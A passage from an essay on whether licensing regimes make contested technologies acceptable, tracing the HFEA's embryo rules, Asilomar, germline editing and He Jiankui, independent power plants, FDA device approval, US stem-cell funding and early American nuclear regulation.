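The HFEA would like the power to authorise a process for a trial period at a few clinics, specify what information they must collect, and then extend or withdraw the permission. This should produce better evidence, but according to the 2022 paper it might also lead to more new treatments and more clinical risk. The reform would therefore make it easier to widen the limits and to find out when doing so had been a mistake.

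### A slope or a series of decisions

In Volokh's sense of a slippery slope, one deliberate decision can make another more likely. By this broad definition, the British record is a slippery slope, even though Parliament and the HFEA debated each step. If Britain had banned embryo research in 1990, the HFEA would not now be asking for a 28-day limit on it, and Parliament would probably not have allowed mitochondrial donation in 2015.

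Critics usually make a stronger claim, that people drift into accepting what they would once have refused. The evidence for this is mixed. The 2008 power and the system of reviews and inspections clearly helped by making the limits easier to widen. Inattention may have helped the list of testable conditions to grow, but it can hardly explain the 2015 vote. Without comparable polls, it is impossible to tell what effect licensing had on attitudes.

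The role of interest groups is harder to judge. The number of IVF patients in Britain rose from just over 6,000 in 1991 to nearly 52,000 in 2021, and most clinics are now private. Four of the 14 HFEA members at the November 2024 meeting declared interests connected with fertility services, although nine of the 14 were lay members. The regulator gets 95 percent of its income from activities it can bill for, so it has a stake in how much treatment takes place. But clinics and the HFEA would gain little directly from letting researchers study embryos for longer. IVF also became common in countries with no such regulator, so the industry would probably have grown without one.

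Comparison with the United States suggests that whether licensing permits more depends on the alternative. American companies sell polygenic embryo selection, which the HFEA considers unlawful in Britain. However, British clinics are allowed to offer mitochondrial donation, which American law blocks. Licensing has allowed more than a ban would have, but so far it has been stricter on polygenic scores than a lightly regulated market.

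The limits have also moved in a consistent direction. Parliament and the HFEA have mostly allowed new work when its purpose was to prevent or understand serious disease, and they have refused to let parents choose a child's sex because they prefer a boy or a girl. They seem to have applied a principle to new science through a series of deliberate decisions, which licensing made easier, rather than lost control of the limits. The list of testable conditions may be an exception. Whether the decisions were deliberate will matter little to someone who thinks it is always wrong to destroy a human embryo, because each one expanded what the law permits.

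## How rules for research changed what scientists consider acceptable

Britain's decision to license embryo research narrowed the HFEA's later debate to the time limit. Debate within a profession can narrow in the same way without a law or a regulator.

Once a respected body publishes the conditions under which scientists may do something, those who want to do it can turn each condition into a research project. People who think it wrong in principle have no comparable research to do, because no experiment could answer their objection. As researchers meet the conditions, refusing to let them go ahead looks more and more like breaking a promise. The profession's debate has shifted from whether to do it to how, even though the profession may never have agreed that it was right.

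Technical progress could produce the same shift without published conditions, since scientists have little reason to discuss how to do something nobody can do. Two cases from genetics show how hard it is to separate the two explanations.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genes from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. After one of his students described the plan at a workshop, the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned him to object. Pollack worried about putting such a virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists to pause some kinds of experiment, and they voluntarily did. In February 1975 about 150 molecular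 biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what to do next.

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reports that participants were particularly concerned with whether the pause in the research should end and, if so, how the work could go ahead with minimal risk. It quickly concludes that most of the work should proceed with safeguards, and most of its four pages describe those safeguards. There was a good reason to resume, since a pause could not produce the evidence needed to end it. The French biologist Philippe Kourilsky later made this point by asking how anyone could find out the real danger without experimenting.

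The main rule was that containment should match the estimated risk. The safest experiments needed only ordinary precautions, such as lab coats and a ban on eating. The riskiest needed air locks, showers on the way out, and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Scientists were to put off a few experiments, including those with genes for toxins or DNA from highly dangerous germs. The organisers expected to revise the containment levels up or down as they learned more.

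This scheme had no place for objections unrelated to physical danger. Berg knew of such objections from Leon Kass, a critic of the new biology, whom he had met at a dinner in 1970 and later exchanged letters with. But the Asilomar meeting was about biological hazards. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private" (quoted in Hurlbut 2019). The radical magazine Science for the People made a similar complaint in *Gene Implantation*, pointing out that almost everyone invited to Asilomar directed research.

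The rules persuaded most molecular biologists that they could responsibly go back to work, but did much less to persuade the public. Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in the years after the Asilomar agreement, describes half a decade of angry hearings and town meetings, along with bills in Congress and attempts to stop the research in court. Some biologists also objected. At a 1976 hearing held by the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, Maxine Singer, one of the organisers of Asilomar, spoke for the research, while the biologists George Wald, Ruth Hubbard and Jonathan King were among its critics, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Engineering the Genes*.

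### Why the controls loosened

The NIH modelled its 1976 guidelines on Asilomar's containment rules. By the early 1980s it had removed nearly all the controls. On the simplest account, scientists had feared the unknown, found the danger smaller than they thought, and relaxed the rules. Berg and colleagues had said this might happen. They also expected weakened bacteria to make the experiments safer by many orders of magnitude, which would justify looser rules even if the original fears had been sound.

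In *Molecular Politics*, the historian Susan Wright describes a struggle among scientists, corporations and other interest groups for control of the technology, and rejects the idea that policy simply followed the facts. In her account, the struggle was over patents and the future of genetic research as well as public safety. Within a few years, officials' main concern changed from avoiding serious hazards to freeing a promising industry, although much scientific uncertainty remained.

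The Asilomar statement suggests a way to test these accounts, because it lists what scientists did not know in 1975. They knew little about whether laboratory bacteria could survive outside the lab, and even less about whether foreign genes would help or hinder that survival. If evidence drove the relaxation, controls should have loosened as researchers answered these questions. If interests drove it, controls should have loosened when scientists and companies wanted more freedom, whether or not the questions had been answered. The uncertainty Wright describes counts in favour of her view, but it doesn't show that regulators were wrong to relax the controls, because they can reasonably do that before they have removed every doubt.

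The two accounts also overlap, since people with an interest in the research can influence which evidence is collected and how much is considered enough. Berg and colleagues admitted that molecular biologists did not generally study how bacteria survive in the wild, and that someone would have to arrange for them to work with people who did. New evidence probably made looser rules defensible, and pressure from scientists and industry probably made the change faster and more complete. That pressure worries critics of licensing because it means that people who accept strict conditions at the start can't count on them to last.

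### From "irresponsible" to "might be permitted"

By 2015 scientists had a much more precise tool, CRISPR, which Jennifer Doudna's laboratory at Berkeley had adapted from a bacterial defence system in 2012. It can cut DNA at a chosen place. Doctors can use it to edit cells in a patient's body without affecting the patient's children. But if someone edits an embryo and places it in a womb, the child may pass the change on to later generations. This is called germline editing, and many people thought it should never happen.

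In December 2015 the science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit on human gene editing in Washington, which the organisers presented as Asilomar's successor. David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar, chaired it, and Berg sat on the committee. The organisers concluded in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015) that it would be irresponsible to use germline editing in patients "unless and until" researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed that the proposed use was appropriate. They added that the question should be revisited regularly. This was already a conditional refusal, though researchers could not meet the second condition through laboratory work.

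Fourteen months later a committee of the US National Academies went further, concluding that clinical trials of germline editing "might be permitted" after much more research, for compelling reasons and under strict oversight. Its report, *Human Genome Editing* (2017), lists ten criteria. Among other things, there must be no reasonable alternative, the aim must be to prevent a serious disease, and researchers must have plans to follow the children's descendants and credible data on the risks.

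The public's role changed too. Under the 2015 wording, a divided society was a reason to wait. The 2017 criteria instead included "broad ongoing participation and input by the public", which scientists could obtain even if the public remained divided.

Françoise Baylis, a philosopher who had served on the 2015 committee, objected at once, asking in *Human Germline Genome Editing* (2017) how the American academies had moved the practice from "irresponsible" to "permissible" in 14 months. Marcy Darnovsky of the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group, called the report's conclusions "unsettling and disappointing" in a statement the group published.

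The committee's answer to such critics was that people opposed to germline editing might even find its criteria strict enough to prevent every trial. US law already prevented such trials, because Congress had barred the FDA from considering them. But the committee also admitted that terms such as "reasonable alternatives" and "serious disease" were necessarily vague and that societies would interpret them differently. The criteria could therefore block every trial or very few, depending on who applied them.

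Richard Hynes, the committee's co-chair, said in Relias Media's *Committee Says Human Genome Editing Ethically Permissible* that people had always assumed nobody would edit the germline, but that it was no longer credible to say never. This was largely for technical reasons. The committee noted that CRISPR had made editing so efficient and precise that uses which had seemed theoretical were now possible. Doudna has since dated the turning point to 2015, when scientists first reported using CRISPR on human embryos. She says the question now is how germline editing will happen and whether anyone can control it. On her account, the report recorded a shift that had already happened.

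Another of its authors, the law professor Gary Marchant, saw a problem with leaving the details to regulators. Arizona State University's *How do we regulate advanced technologies along social or ethical lines?* (2017) reports his point that American agencies are generally allowed to consider only whether a product is safe and effective, while the public's worries about such technologies are mostly ethical, religious and social. He proposed several remedies, such as a separate agency for ethical questions. Without one, an argument about whether to edit embryos becomes an argument about safety when it reaches a regulator.

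### He Jiankui and the ten criteria

The Shenzhen biophysicist He Jiankui was the first person known to have used germline editing to produce children. Jon Cohen, a reporter for Science, gives the fullest account in *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’ behind the world’s first gene-edited babies* (2019). In January 2017 He Jiankui told a small meeting in California that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible". The American report came out a few weeks later, and on 7 March he asked a hospital ethics committee to approve a trial that would create gene-edited babies while those problems remained unsolved.

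In his application, He Jiankui assured the reviewers that the US academies had, "for the first time", approved the idea of editing human embryos to treat serious disease. The application appears in MIT Technology Review's *Who has the authority to say yes or no to gene-modified babies?*, which points out that the academies are not a regulator and that they had said in their report that germline editing was not ready for human trials.

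He Jiankui recruited couples in which the man had HIV and used CRISPR to try to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to infect immune cells. Twin girls were born in the autumn of 2018. The news broke that November, just before a second summit in Hong Kong. At a dinner there, Alta Charo, who had chaired the 2017 committee with Hynes, asked him whether he understood the principles in its report. "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria," he replied. The table compares six of those criteria with what he did.

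| Criterion in the 2017 report | What happened |
|---|---|
| No reasonable alternative | Washing the sperm before IVF already kept the father's HIV from reaching the child |
| Only to prevent a serious disease | HIV is serious, but the children were not going to inherit it |
| Only genes shown to cause the disease or strongly predispose people to it | CCR5 gives HIV a way into cells, but people with the normal gene are healthy |
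| Credible data on risks and benefits | Five weeks before applying, he had said that important safety problems remained |
| Rigorous oversight | The hospital denied that its ethics committee had met and suspected that the signatures were forged |
| Maximum transparency | The public learned of the trial from a journalist after the twins' birth |

Vague wording can explain only part of this. He Jiankui could argue that HIV was a serious disease and that families suffered from its stigma, but he could hardly have thought that a secret trial was transparent.

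Benjamin Hurlbut thinks the report helped to bring about the experiment because it did not set a clear enough limit. Dickenson and Darnovsky (2019), in *Did a Permissive Scientific Culture Encourage the ‘CRISPR babies’ experiment?*, add that He Jiankui had been invited to speak at several meetings on gene editing, including some about its ethics. Hynes replied that it was "straining the facts" to say anything in the report gave He Jiankui licence. Charo asked whether anyone could believe he would have stopped if the committee had recommended a moratorium.

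The timing partly supports each side. He Jiankui was already editing embryos in the laboratory before the report appeared, so it cannot have given him the idea. Yet he applied to start the trial within weeks of its publication and cited it as his authority. He may have believed the report supported him, or he may have picked the most impressive document available to get an ambitious plan past a committee. If the signatures were forged, he may not have needed to persuade a committee at all. Hurlbut himself, in *Decoding the CRISPR-baby stories* (2021), also attributes influence to the stories scientists tell about how science advances and how its heroes are made.

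He Jiankui's behaviour in Hong Kong suggests that he had at least misjudged how other scientists would react. Doudna recalled that he seemed surprised by the criticism and asked her whether he should mention the babies in his talk. Someone who expected universal condemnation would probably not have needed to ask. This is evidence that he thought other scientists would come to accept the experiment, but it is weaker evidence that the report had convinced him they would.

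His colleagues' reactions may have contributed. His publicist later listed about 60 people outside the study who had known or suspected what he was doing. Some objected strongly. Matthew Porteus, who had helped write the 2017 report, spent more than half an hour telling him that the plan was wrong, then assumed he had dissuaded him. When the Nobel laureate Craig Mello heard of the pregnancy, he warned of the risk to the child's health and wrote that he would "rather not be kept in the loop". None of them made it public. William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist and Benjamin's father, had also tried to talk him out of it, and said afterwards that people had been unsure what to do. The criteria for a good trial included no guidance on whom to contact about a bad one.

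### After the births

The organisers of the Hong Kong summit condemned the experiment as irresponsible and said the risks were still too great for any trial. But the same statement said that "it is time to define a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards such trials (National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit on Human Genome Editing* (2018)). The scandal had become a reason to work out the conditions in more detail, although it might have revived support for a ban. Michigan Public (2018) reported that the presidents of two American academies and the Chinese Academy of Sciences also called for global standards so that embryo editing could move ahead safely and ethically.

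Catholic News Agency's *Scientists join call for moratorium on embryonic gene editing* describes a letter in which other scientists backed a moratorium and complained that He Jiankui had acted without clear medical need, public discussion or regulatory approval. A moratorium would have put the burden of justifying further work on those who wanted to resume it, whereas people who set out a pathway assume that someone will eventually complete it.

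In China, He Jiankui lost his university post, and in 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. The state news agency reported that the court blamed him and his accomplices for using a technique that had not been proved safe and effective. Lei and Qiu (2020), in *Chinese Bioethicists*, found the reported wording ambiguous. On one reading, the main offence was acting too soon. China also tightened its rules on work with human embryos.

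The American academies and Britain's Royal Society set up an international commission to say what a responsible pathway would require. They had some reason to hurry, because a Russian scientist was seeking approval to implant embryos edited to prevent inherited deafness, although the Russian health ministry called clinical use premature (National Academies' *One Year After Hong Kong Summit*). Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha (2019), in *Democratic Governance of Human Germline Genome Editing*, thought the commission premature. They objected to a single body convened by scientists setting the world's agenda, because that body would also decide what question was being asked.

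The commission's report, *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), began with a stricter technical standard than the 2017 criteria. Under that standard, nobody should try to establish a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had clearly shown that they could make precise changes reliably and without causing unwanted ones. Discussing how to do something can therefore lead to tougher conditions as well as looser ones. But when a decision depends on a technical standard, technical progress can change it.

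Two studies published in 2026 edited human embryos much more precisely than before, using base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) reports the reaction of Amander Clark, a biologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who was not involved in the studies. Six years earlier she had thought gene editing in human embryos was a "non-starter". She now thought the work restored the possibility of using it for treatment. Better precision would be a good reason to reconsider if her doubts had been about safety, but it would not persuade someone who thought it wrong to alter future generations at all.

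Companies have also entered the field. In 2025 at least three American start-ups were considering editing embryos for pregnancies: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive (Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*). Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. One of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics, which is testing gene editors on cells from embryos donated by couples with serious genetic disorders in their families. She wants to convince the world that the benefits outweigh the risks, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (2026). At a meeting of about 100 enthusiasts in Berkeley in June 2025, Undark also found clear interest in engineering smarter and stronger children, which the 2017 criteria were supposed to rule out.

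Germline editing is still illegal in 70 countries, by Hunt's count, and American companies cannot lawfully use edited embryos to make babies. Jamie Metzl, who served on a World Health Organization committee that drew up a framework for governing the technology, complains that far too little has come of it. Scientists and investors are preparing for a practice that most of the relevant governments have neither approved nor planned for.

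### What guidelines leave out

In both cases leading scientists took charge of the question and answered it mainly by setting safety conditions. After Asilomar this worked quickly, because the technique was ready, most molecular biologists wanted to use it, and laboratories could build the containment they needed. The main objection was physical danger, which better containment could reduce. Germline editing faced existing laws and a moral objection that safety measures could not resolve, and the technique was still unreliable. The professional debate shifted considerably, but the only known births came from an experiment that the profession condemned.

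The two cases therefore support a limited version of the critics' claim. Publishing conditions for a practice can help make it acceptable for specialists to discuss and give them a programme of work, even when public opinion and the law do not change. It is uncertain how much the conditions add to the effect of the technology itself, because in both cases scientists wrote them just as the work was becoming possible.

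Licences could affect professional norms more than guidelines do, because they add legal permission to expert approval. But they also provide controls that guidelines lack. The 2017 committee supplied only one of the four parts of Scott's typical licensing scheme, the conditions. It had no power to receive applications, inspect laboratories or punish anyone, and its members had asked governments to do these things. The NIH guidelines had more force because the agency paid for much of the research.

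He Jiankui cited the committee's criteria and judged for himself whether he had met them. Under a scheme like the British one for embryo research, he would have had to convince a regulator, and colleagues with doubts would have known where to report them. He might still have gone ahead in secret, as he apparently did with a forged ethics approval, but he could not have claimed that a foreign report gave him permission.

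## Whether a licence brings investment and further development

Even a technology that specialists accept needs someone to pay for its development, and a licence can make investors more willing to do so. Investors could lose everything they put in if a court or a new government banned the activity, and legal permission lowers that risk. A licence can also protect a firm from lawsuits. In the United States, makers of the riskiest medical devices can defeat many injury claims under state law because the FDA has approved their product. Investors who cannot judge an unfamiliar technology may take a licence as a sign of quality, as doctors seem to do when the FDA approves a new use for a drug. Once several firms hold licences, they have a shared interest in keeping the activity legal.

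But licences also cost money and take time. In a survey of 204 mostly young device companies, the average cost of meeting the FDA's requirements was $75 million for a high-risk device and $24 million for a moderate-risk one (cited in Rogers 2025, *Regulating the Innovators*). Delay also uses up patent protection, because a patent's term runs from its filing date (*The European Medical Device Ecosystem*). Firms without the money to wait may never enter the market.

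### Independent power in the United States

In the early 1970s American electricity utilities held regional monopolies, so an outsider who built a power plant had almost no way to sell the electricity. In 1978 Congress required utilities to buy power from "qualifying facilities". To get this status, a developer filed basic facts with the federal energy regulator, which checked that the plant met the law's ownership and technical requirements. The status worked like a light facilitative licence, but it also brought financial benefits. Utilities had to pay what it would have cost them to generate the same power, and owners could write off their investment over five years instead of fifteen.

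Sine, Haveman and Tolbert (2005), in *Risky Business?*, studied 2,067 qualifying facilities in California and New York from 1980 to 1992, almost half the national total. They modelled the time between one founding and the next to estimate how much each change in the industry sped up foundings. The model allowed for influences such as gas prices, interest rates and the size of each state's economy. They estimated the effects separately for "green" plants, which used sources such as wind and sunlight, and "brown" plants, which mostly burned natural gas.

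At first the utilities fought the law in court, which made it hard for developers to raise money. In May 1983 the Supreme Court upheld the rules that forced utilities to connect the new plants and pay the set price. The founding rate then rose by 39.6 percent for green plants and 26.5 percent for brown ones. One entrepreneur told the researchers that legal uncertainty led their firm to hire more lawyers and take fewer risks.

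Sine and colleagues expected the larger effect on green power plants, because they think a small improvement in the odds matters most to people whose odds are poor. In their hypothetical example, a change in the law adds five percentage points to every new firm's chance of success. The probability of someone founding a firm that uses an unfamiliar technology then rises from 19 to 28 percent, compared with a rise from 44 to 51 percent for an established technology. If they are right, legal security helps the technologies that investors trust least the most. That gives opponents of licensing reason to worry, since the technologies they object to are often new.

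The ruling made the industry look respectable, but it also secured a guaranteed buyer at a set price. When that price rose by one cent per kilowatt-hour, the founding rate rose by 27.3 percent for green plants and 10.7 percent for brown ones. The study therefore shows that firms respond to a secure legal right to sell, but it does not show how they would respond to permission alone.

Developers could apply for the status when they had only proposed a plant, so a rise in foundings doesn't show how many plants went on to produce electricity. In *From Plan to Plant*, a study of the same industry, Sine, David and Mitsuhashi (2007) found that formal certification by an authorised body made a planned plant more likely to start operating, and that it helped more when the industry had little legitimacy. This suggests that certificates worked partly by reassuring people, who needed less reassurance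 once the industry was well established. But better-prepared developers may have been more likely to get certified, which could make the effect look larger than it was.

Federal recognition did not reassure everyone. A founder of a plant that burned landfill methane needed four years to get local building permits. Some residents and officials feared an explosion, although capturing the gas made the site safer. The founder had to bus people to the plant and show them around.

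The new market also seems to have helped the technology improve. The estimated cost of wind power fell from 30 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1980 to 5 cents in 1990, and Sine and colleagues attribute the drop to the firms that entered the market in those years.

### Licence-holders as an interest group

The independent producers formed a trade association in California in 1982 and another in New York in 1986, and lobbied their state governments for better terms. The Californian association pressed for tax credits, standard contracts and a favourable formula for the price that utilities had to pay. Volokh expects a first legal step to create interest groups of this kind.

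Sine and colleagues found that, from a year after each association formed, the founding rate was 89 percent higher for brown plants but only 22 percent higher for green ones. The Californian association began as a lobby for cogenerators, plants that use spare heat from industry, and nearly all of these burned fossil fuels. By 1987 people from cogeneration firms held more than half the seats on its board. The variety of new plants also fell by about a third. The lobby therefore seems to have helped its leading members' technology much more than the rest of the industry.

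It is hard to know how much of the growth came from lobbying. The associations also held conferences and shared information about which plants worked well, which may have encouraged newcomers just as much. There were also only two associations, and in California the study's measures of the association and of the Supreme Court ruling start about six months apart, so some of the growth the researchers attribute to one may be due to the other.

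### The cost of going first

Medical devices provide better evidence on delay. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2017) compared the first firm to seek FDA approval for a new kind of device with the firms that followed. Pioneers spent 7.2 months (34 percent) longer in approval, which implies roughly 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a follower. She estimates that a delay of this length adds at least 7 percent to the cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Small firms were less likely to be pioneers, perhaps because they were least able to cover the cost of the delay.

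Approval times fell meaningfully once the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device, while the novelty of the technology had little to do with the delay. Much of the delay therefore seems to have arisen because nobody had settled what evidence a firm should provide. This supports the view that clear rules help later entrants. It does not show that a licence speeds development overall, because every device in the comparison needed approval. The pattern may not hold for other products, since earlier research on drugs found that pioneers had an advantage with the regulator.

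Rogers comes closer to testing the effect of the licence itself, by studying what happened when the FDA relaxed its requirements for some types of device and not others. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. When it moved a type from the strictest class to the middle one, patent filings and applications to the FDA rose by 140 to 315 percent relative to similar devices, and the number of first-time entrants rose by 600 percent. When it moved a type from the middle class to the lowest, where most firms need only register their facilities, patents rose modestly and first-time entrants rose by 72 percent. Small firms and those with little experience of the FDA gained the most.

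Firms with devices in the lowest class also lose the protection from lawsuits that FDA clearance has often given them. Patents and new entry still rose, so for these devices, saving money and time apparently mattered more to firms than that protection. Serious injuries and malfunctions also fell, which Rogers attributes partly to firms taking more care once customers could sue them more easily.

Rogers excluded cases in which manufacturers had asked the FDA for the change. Patent filings rose more than twice as much after those changes, presumably because firms ask for lighter rules when they have something ready to sell. Licence-holders can therefore push to loosen a licence as well as defend it.

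These results make it hard to argue that a demanding licence generally speeds development. But they come from established products such as soft contact lenses, which doctors and patients already trusted. As Carpenter and colleagues' model predicts, official approval might be worth more to the maker of a disputed new technology. It could then justify a higher cost. A regulator can also reduce delay without giving up its veto. Chandra, Kao and colleagues found that an FDA programme to speed up promising drugs shortened clinical development by 23 percent without affecting the drugs' safety record.

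### American stem cells after 2001

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but scientists originally obtained them by destroying human embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support research on human embryonic stem cells only if it used existing cell lines. Scientists could still create new lines with private or state money, unless their state forbade it. The policy therefore tests the effect of withholding money rather than permission.

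*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured the effect by counting how many papers in the United States and elsewhere cited 16 founding papers in stem cell research each year. It did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. That field had taken off at about the same time, also with American scientists in the lead, but the policy did not affect it. If the American share of new work fell in stem cells but not in RNA interference, the policy was the likely cause.

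| Period | American stem-cell research compared with what the RNA interference papers predicted |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002–2003 | 59% lower |
| 2004–2007 | 29% lower |

By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant. The top 25 American universities had recovered almost completely, but other institutions only partly. Harvard, for example, set up a stem cell institute in 2004 that had attracted about $50 million from donors by 2006, and it kept this work physically separate from anything federally funded. Other researchers worked with colleagues abroad. American papers with foreign co-authors declined in 2001 but not afterwards. State money contributed little at first, since no state paid out research grants until December 2005.

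When Furman and colleagues compared embryonic stem-cell research with other stem-cell research, American output was significantly lower only in 2002 and 2003. They give this result less weight because scientists who lost funding for embryonic work could easily switch to adult or animal stem cells, which would have affected both sides of the comparison.

The policy was more generous than it looks from these figures, because the federal government had never before paid for research on human embryonic stem cells, although the Clinton administration had been about to start. Yet scientists had expected more, and American work fell behind. The decline began in 2001, too early for most papers to reflect a decision made that August, so uncertainty after the 2000 election probably contributed. But the low point came in 2003, well after the rules had become clear. Clear rules were evidently not enough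 to revive the research while they still kept federal money from the cell lines that scientists most wanted to use.

### Whether the Warnock settlement attracted investment

Verity Harding, a former head of policy at the AI company DeepMind, argues in *AI Needs You* (2024) that the political, moral and legal clarity of the Warnock settlement encouraged investment and helped Britain build a thriving life-sciences industry. The case of the independent power plants makes this plausible, because developers built more of them after the Supreme Court removed a serious legal threat. British embryo research faced a similar threat in 1985, when the Commons backed a ban.

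The timing complicates her argument. The Warnock Report of 1984 did not make the law clear, and an investor reading the news in February 1985 would have thought the research was about to become illegal. Legal certainty came only with the 1990 Act. "Life sciences" is also a broad term. Most companies that develop drugs or diagnostic tests never handle a human embryo, so their growth is weak evidence of the effect of a law on embryos. Fertility clinics are a better test, but IVF also became a large business in the United States without a national licence.

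A proper test of the claim would need yearly figures for private investment in British fertility clinics and embryo research, starting several years before 1990. It would also need the same figures for British biotechnology that required no embryo licence, and for fertility and embryo work in countries that passed no such law. If Harding is right, investment in the licensed work should have grown faster after 1990 than in either comparison group. Nobody seems to have assembled these figures. Letters and business plans from the time could also show whether investors had the law in mind.

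Even with the figures, the cause would be hard to establish. Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* points out that regulations usually change as part of wider economic, political or social shifts. By 1990 British doctors were testing embryos for genetic disease, which might have attracted money under any law that allowed it. Parliament had also debated the question for years, so investors could have acted before the final vote. Similarly, Furman and colleagues decided that they could not estimate the effect of stem-cell policies outside the United States because no other country had made a sudden, unexpected change that affected enough researchers.

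Their data give a rough idea of where the early research took place, though they count papers rather than money. Five of the 16 founding papers had lead addresses in the United States, four in Israel and two in England. Britain was also one of the main sources of papers building on that work before 2002, which is consistent with Harding's account. Germany was another, although its law barred scientists from creating embryonic stem-cell lines.

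## Technologies that were licensed and stayed contested: nuclear power, shale gas and genetically modified food

The American experience with nuclear power suggests that a licence does not reliably make a technology respectable. The federal government has licensed commercial reactors since the 1950s, and for the first two decades the licensing agency also had a legal duty to promote the industry. Yet *Nuclear Cognition* (2022), a review of 50 years of research on attitudes to nuclear energy, found that about as many Americans oppose it as support it. Few on either side feel strongly, and most think about nuclear energy only when pollsters ask them about it.

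### An agency with two jobs

Private companies could not build reactors until Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which already ran the nuclear weapons programme, to encourage commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its dangers. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) concludes that these duties proved incompatible within one agency. Because the AEC put weapons and promotion first, people gradually stopped trusting it on safety.

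Officials at the US Atomic Energy Commission cared about safety, partly because they knew that one bad accident could destroy the industry. But they were also afraid of regulating too much. In 1955 commissioner Willard Libby worried that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

A company needed a construction permit from the AEC to build a reactor and an operating licence to run it. The AEC granted the permit if it had "reasonable assurance" that the company could build and run the reactor safely, and the licence once the finished plant met the safety requirements. Companies could start building while some safety questions were unresolved. AEC officials knew that this was debatable, but they saw no other way to develop the technology quickly.

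The risks of this approach became public in 1956, when a group of utilities applied to build an advanced type of reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside experts reported that too little information was available to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. While the AEC was still considering the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The AEC refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy of the experts' report, and in August it approved the permit three to one. Harold Vance, who voted in favour, admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily do this, but said waiting might delay "a very important program".

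Members of Congress were furious, and in 1957 Senator Clinton Anderson attached new requirements to a bill that offered reactor owners $500 million of government insurance against accidents. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to publish its experts' reports and hold a public hearing on every reactor application. It disliked these terms but accepted them to get the insurance. The law removed a serious obstacle to investment, and the hearings it required gave future opponents a place to speak.

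### What opponents did with the hearings

Early polls showed strong support for nuclear power, and orders for reactors rose from 4 in 1965 to 31 in 1967. General Electric and Westinghouse were selling plants at a loss to create a market, and many utilities wanted an alternative to coal as worries about air pollution grew. Both would have increased orders whatever people thought of the licences, so the rise does not show that licensing had the effect its critics fear.

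The boom strained the AEC, whose licensing and inspection work grew by about 600 percent between 1965 and 1970 while its regulatory staff grew by only about 50 percent. The new reactors were also much larger than any in operation. If one lost its cooling water, the fuel might melt through the building meant to contain it, so safety depended heavily on an emergency cooling system.

In small-scale tests in late 1970 and early 1971, about 90 percent of the emergency cooling water escaped without reaching the core. The test equipment differed in many ways from a real reactor, so the results did not prove that the emergency cooling systems would fail. But the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) tried to keep the results quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, and hurried out interim rules. When the results became known, critics called for a halt to licensing. The AEC then held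 hearings that it hoped would settle the question for every plant at once. The hearings took up 135 days over a year and a half and revealed that the AEC's own experts disagreed about the rules.

Opponents also used the hearings on individual reactors. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* describes how John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at a laboratory the AEC funded, testified from 1969 about the cancer risk from small releases of radiation. Most specialists thought they had greatly exaggerated the risk. In June 1971 the AEC nevertheless proposed cutting permitted releases by a factor of about 100, partly to reassure the public. The proposal did little to reassure many critics, who, according to Walker and Wellock, doubted that the AEC would enforce the new limits.

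Delmas and Heiman (2001), in *Government Credible Commitment to the French and American Nuclear Power Industries*, argue that hearings also mattered because of the lawsuits that followed. The public could formally take part at six points in a plant's licensing and construction, and anyone who did could later sue, claiming that officials had ignored their arguments or broken the rules. Suits against the regulator, including pending ones, rose from 15 in 1975 to 83 in 1982. The regulator wrote more rules to protect itself, which gave opponents more grounds to sue. Each delay also added to the interest on a plant's construction loans, so opponents could make a plant uneconomic without convincing anyone it was dangerous.

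Delmas and Heiman use a simple model to explain why the courts became so important. The model places every possible policy on a line from 0, the most favourable to nuclear power, to 10, the most hostile. Congress has a preferred point and tolerates anything near it, because overruling an agency or a court takes effort. If Congress prefers 3 and tolerates anything from 2 to 4, a court that prefers 7 can push policy only as far as 4, since Congress would reverse anything beyond that. Suppose public opposition then moves Congress's preference to 5 and divides its members so much that it tolerates anything from 3 to 7. The same court can now set policy at 7, although its own view hasn't changed. Delmas and Heiman think that American courts were in fact also becoming more sympathetic to opponents of nuclear power.

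French opponents had no such opportunity. Public inquiries there collected written comments but held no hearings, and the courts almost never intervened for long. The government approved every reactor it considered. Support for nuclear power nevertheless fell from 74 percent in 1974 to 47 percent in 1978, and a protest in 1977 against a reactor at Creys-Malville left one person dead and 100 injured. The industry kept growing until it supplied more than three-quarters of France's electricity. France also had few other sources of energy and a single state-owned utility, so its legal system only partly explains this growth. But the French case is strong evidence that development does not depend on public acceptance.

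### How the American consensus collapsed

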